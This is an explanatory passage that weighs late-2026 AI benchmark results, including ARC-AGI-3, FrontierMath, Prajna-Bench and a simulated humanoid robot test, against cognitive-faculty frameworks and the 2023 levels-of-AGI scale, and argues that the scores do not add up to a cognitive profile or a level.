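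*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the contest's metacognition track, gave seven models 100 questions each in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30.

According to a statistical test, differences this large across the seven models would arise by chance only about twice in 1,000 times. That is good evidence that the models differ, but not that any particular neighbours in the ranking do, such as the models with 0.53 and 0.50. The leaderboard includes only AI models, so a score of 0.58 might be better or worse than a typical person's. All of the models are also well behind the best of late 2026.

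### What the strongest systems have done

The most relevant result for learning comes from ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes the benchmark's games as rewarding learning on the fly and efficient exploration, and a hidden set of games prevents memorization. In March, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

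The lower score is hard to interpret on its own because ARC Prize squares a player's efficiency. If every level counted equally, Astra could have got 70.3% by finishing all of them with about 19% more actions than the baseline person:

(1 ÷ 1.19)² ≈ 0.70

It could also have matched the baseline on seven levels in ten and failed the rest. That would mean it sometimes doesn't learn at all, rather than just learning slightly slowly.

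Even the perfect score reflects only part of the learning faculty in DeepMind's framework. A player has to work out a game's rules and use them straight away, but Burnell and colleagues also want a system to keep what it learns. A model could master a game and retain nothing of it the next day. The games also require perception and planning as well as learning. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to a small language model that plays by writing and running code, which makes it harder to tell which faculty its score reflects.

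The evidence is much stronger for reasoning and problem solving. In March 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. But both scores would put a model at almost the same percentile, near the top of DeepMind's representative sample of adults, because hardly any of them could solve even one of the problems. To see the difference, a tester would have to compare the models with mathematicians, as the 2023 scheme would.

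AI systems have also solved research problems that no person had. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November, AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Specialists had worked on both problems for years. Succeeding where groups of experts had not is close to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, but they require it on virtually every task, and mathematics has the unusual advantage that a computer can check the answer.

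The evidence on physical skills is thinner. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten percentage points. With that average, Astra could have been fairly good at every task, or excellent at six and hopeless at four. The test covers motor control, a small part of the generation faculty, and success in a simulation may not carry over to a real robot. DeepMind's protocol would require a human baseline from people steering the same simulated robot with the same controls.

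None of these results isolates attention. The best evidence on social cognition is still piecemeal. For example, DeepMind's persuasion experiments with Gemini 3 Pro tested only one social skill and did not compare the model with human persuaders.

### Why the scores don't make a profile or a level

This evidence is too thin to draw GPT-6.2 Astra's cognitive profile. Its ARC-AGI-3 score would count toward several faculties, with no obvious way to divide it among them. The FrontierMath score dates from September and may belong to a different model. Astra's performance on Turn Bench and *Prajna-Bench* could only be guessed from the results of other, weaker models.

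The human baselines also differ. ARC-AGI-3's baseline comes from people who finished the games, Turn Bench had five testers, and the *Prajna-Bench* leaderboard includes no people. A percentile from one of these groups wouldn't mean the same as a percentile from another, so a chart combining them would only look like a cognitive profile. More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't fix this unless the same group of people took them all.

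A 2023 level depends instead on the share of cognitive tasks on which the system matches skilled adults, and excellent results in mathematics cover only a few of those tasks. Astra would probably beat the median skilled adult at a great many tasks that involve reading, writing or coding. Whether those amount to "most" cognitive tasks depends on which tasks are counted, and Morris and colleagues left that list for others to write.

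Genewein and colleagues write, without naming a model or giving scores, that current models are already "superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)" to be AGIs. If so, a system needn't reach Legg's stages in order. AI can now make discoveries of the sort Legg associates with full AGI, while perhaps still failing at some of the ordinary tasks that minimal AGI requires.

Because Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with Competent AGI, their judgement also implies that the systems of 2026 are at Level 1, Emerging, on the 2023 scale. Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same level three years earlier. The scale therefore misses most of the progress from a chatbot that struggled with school mathematics to systems that settle famous open problems.
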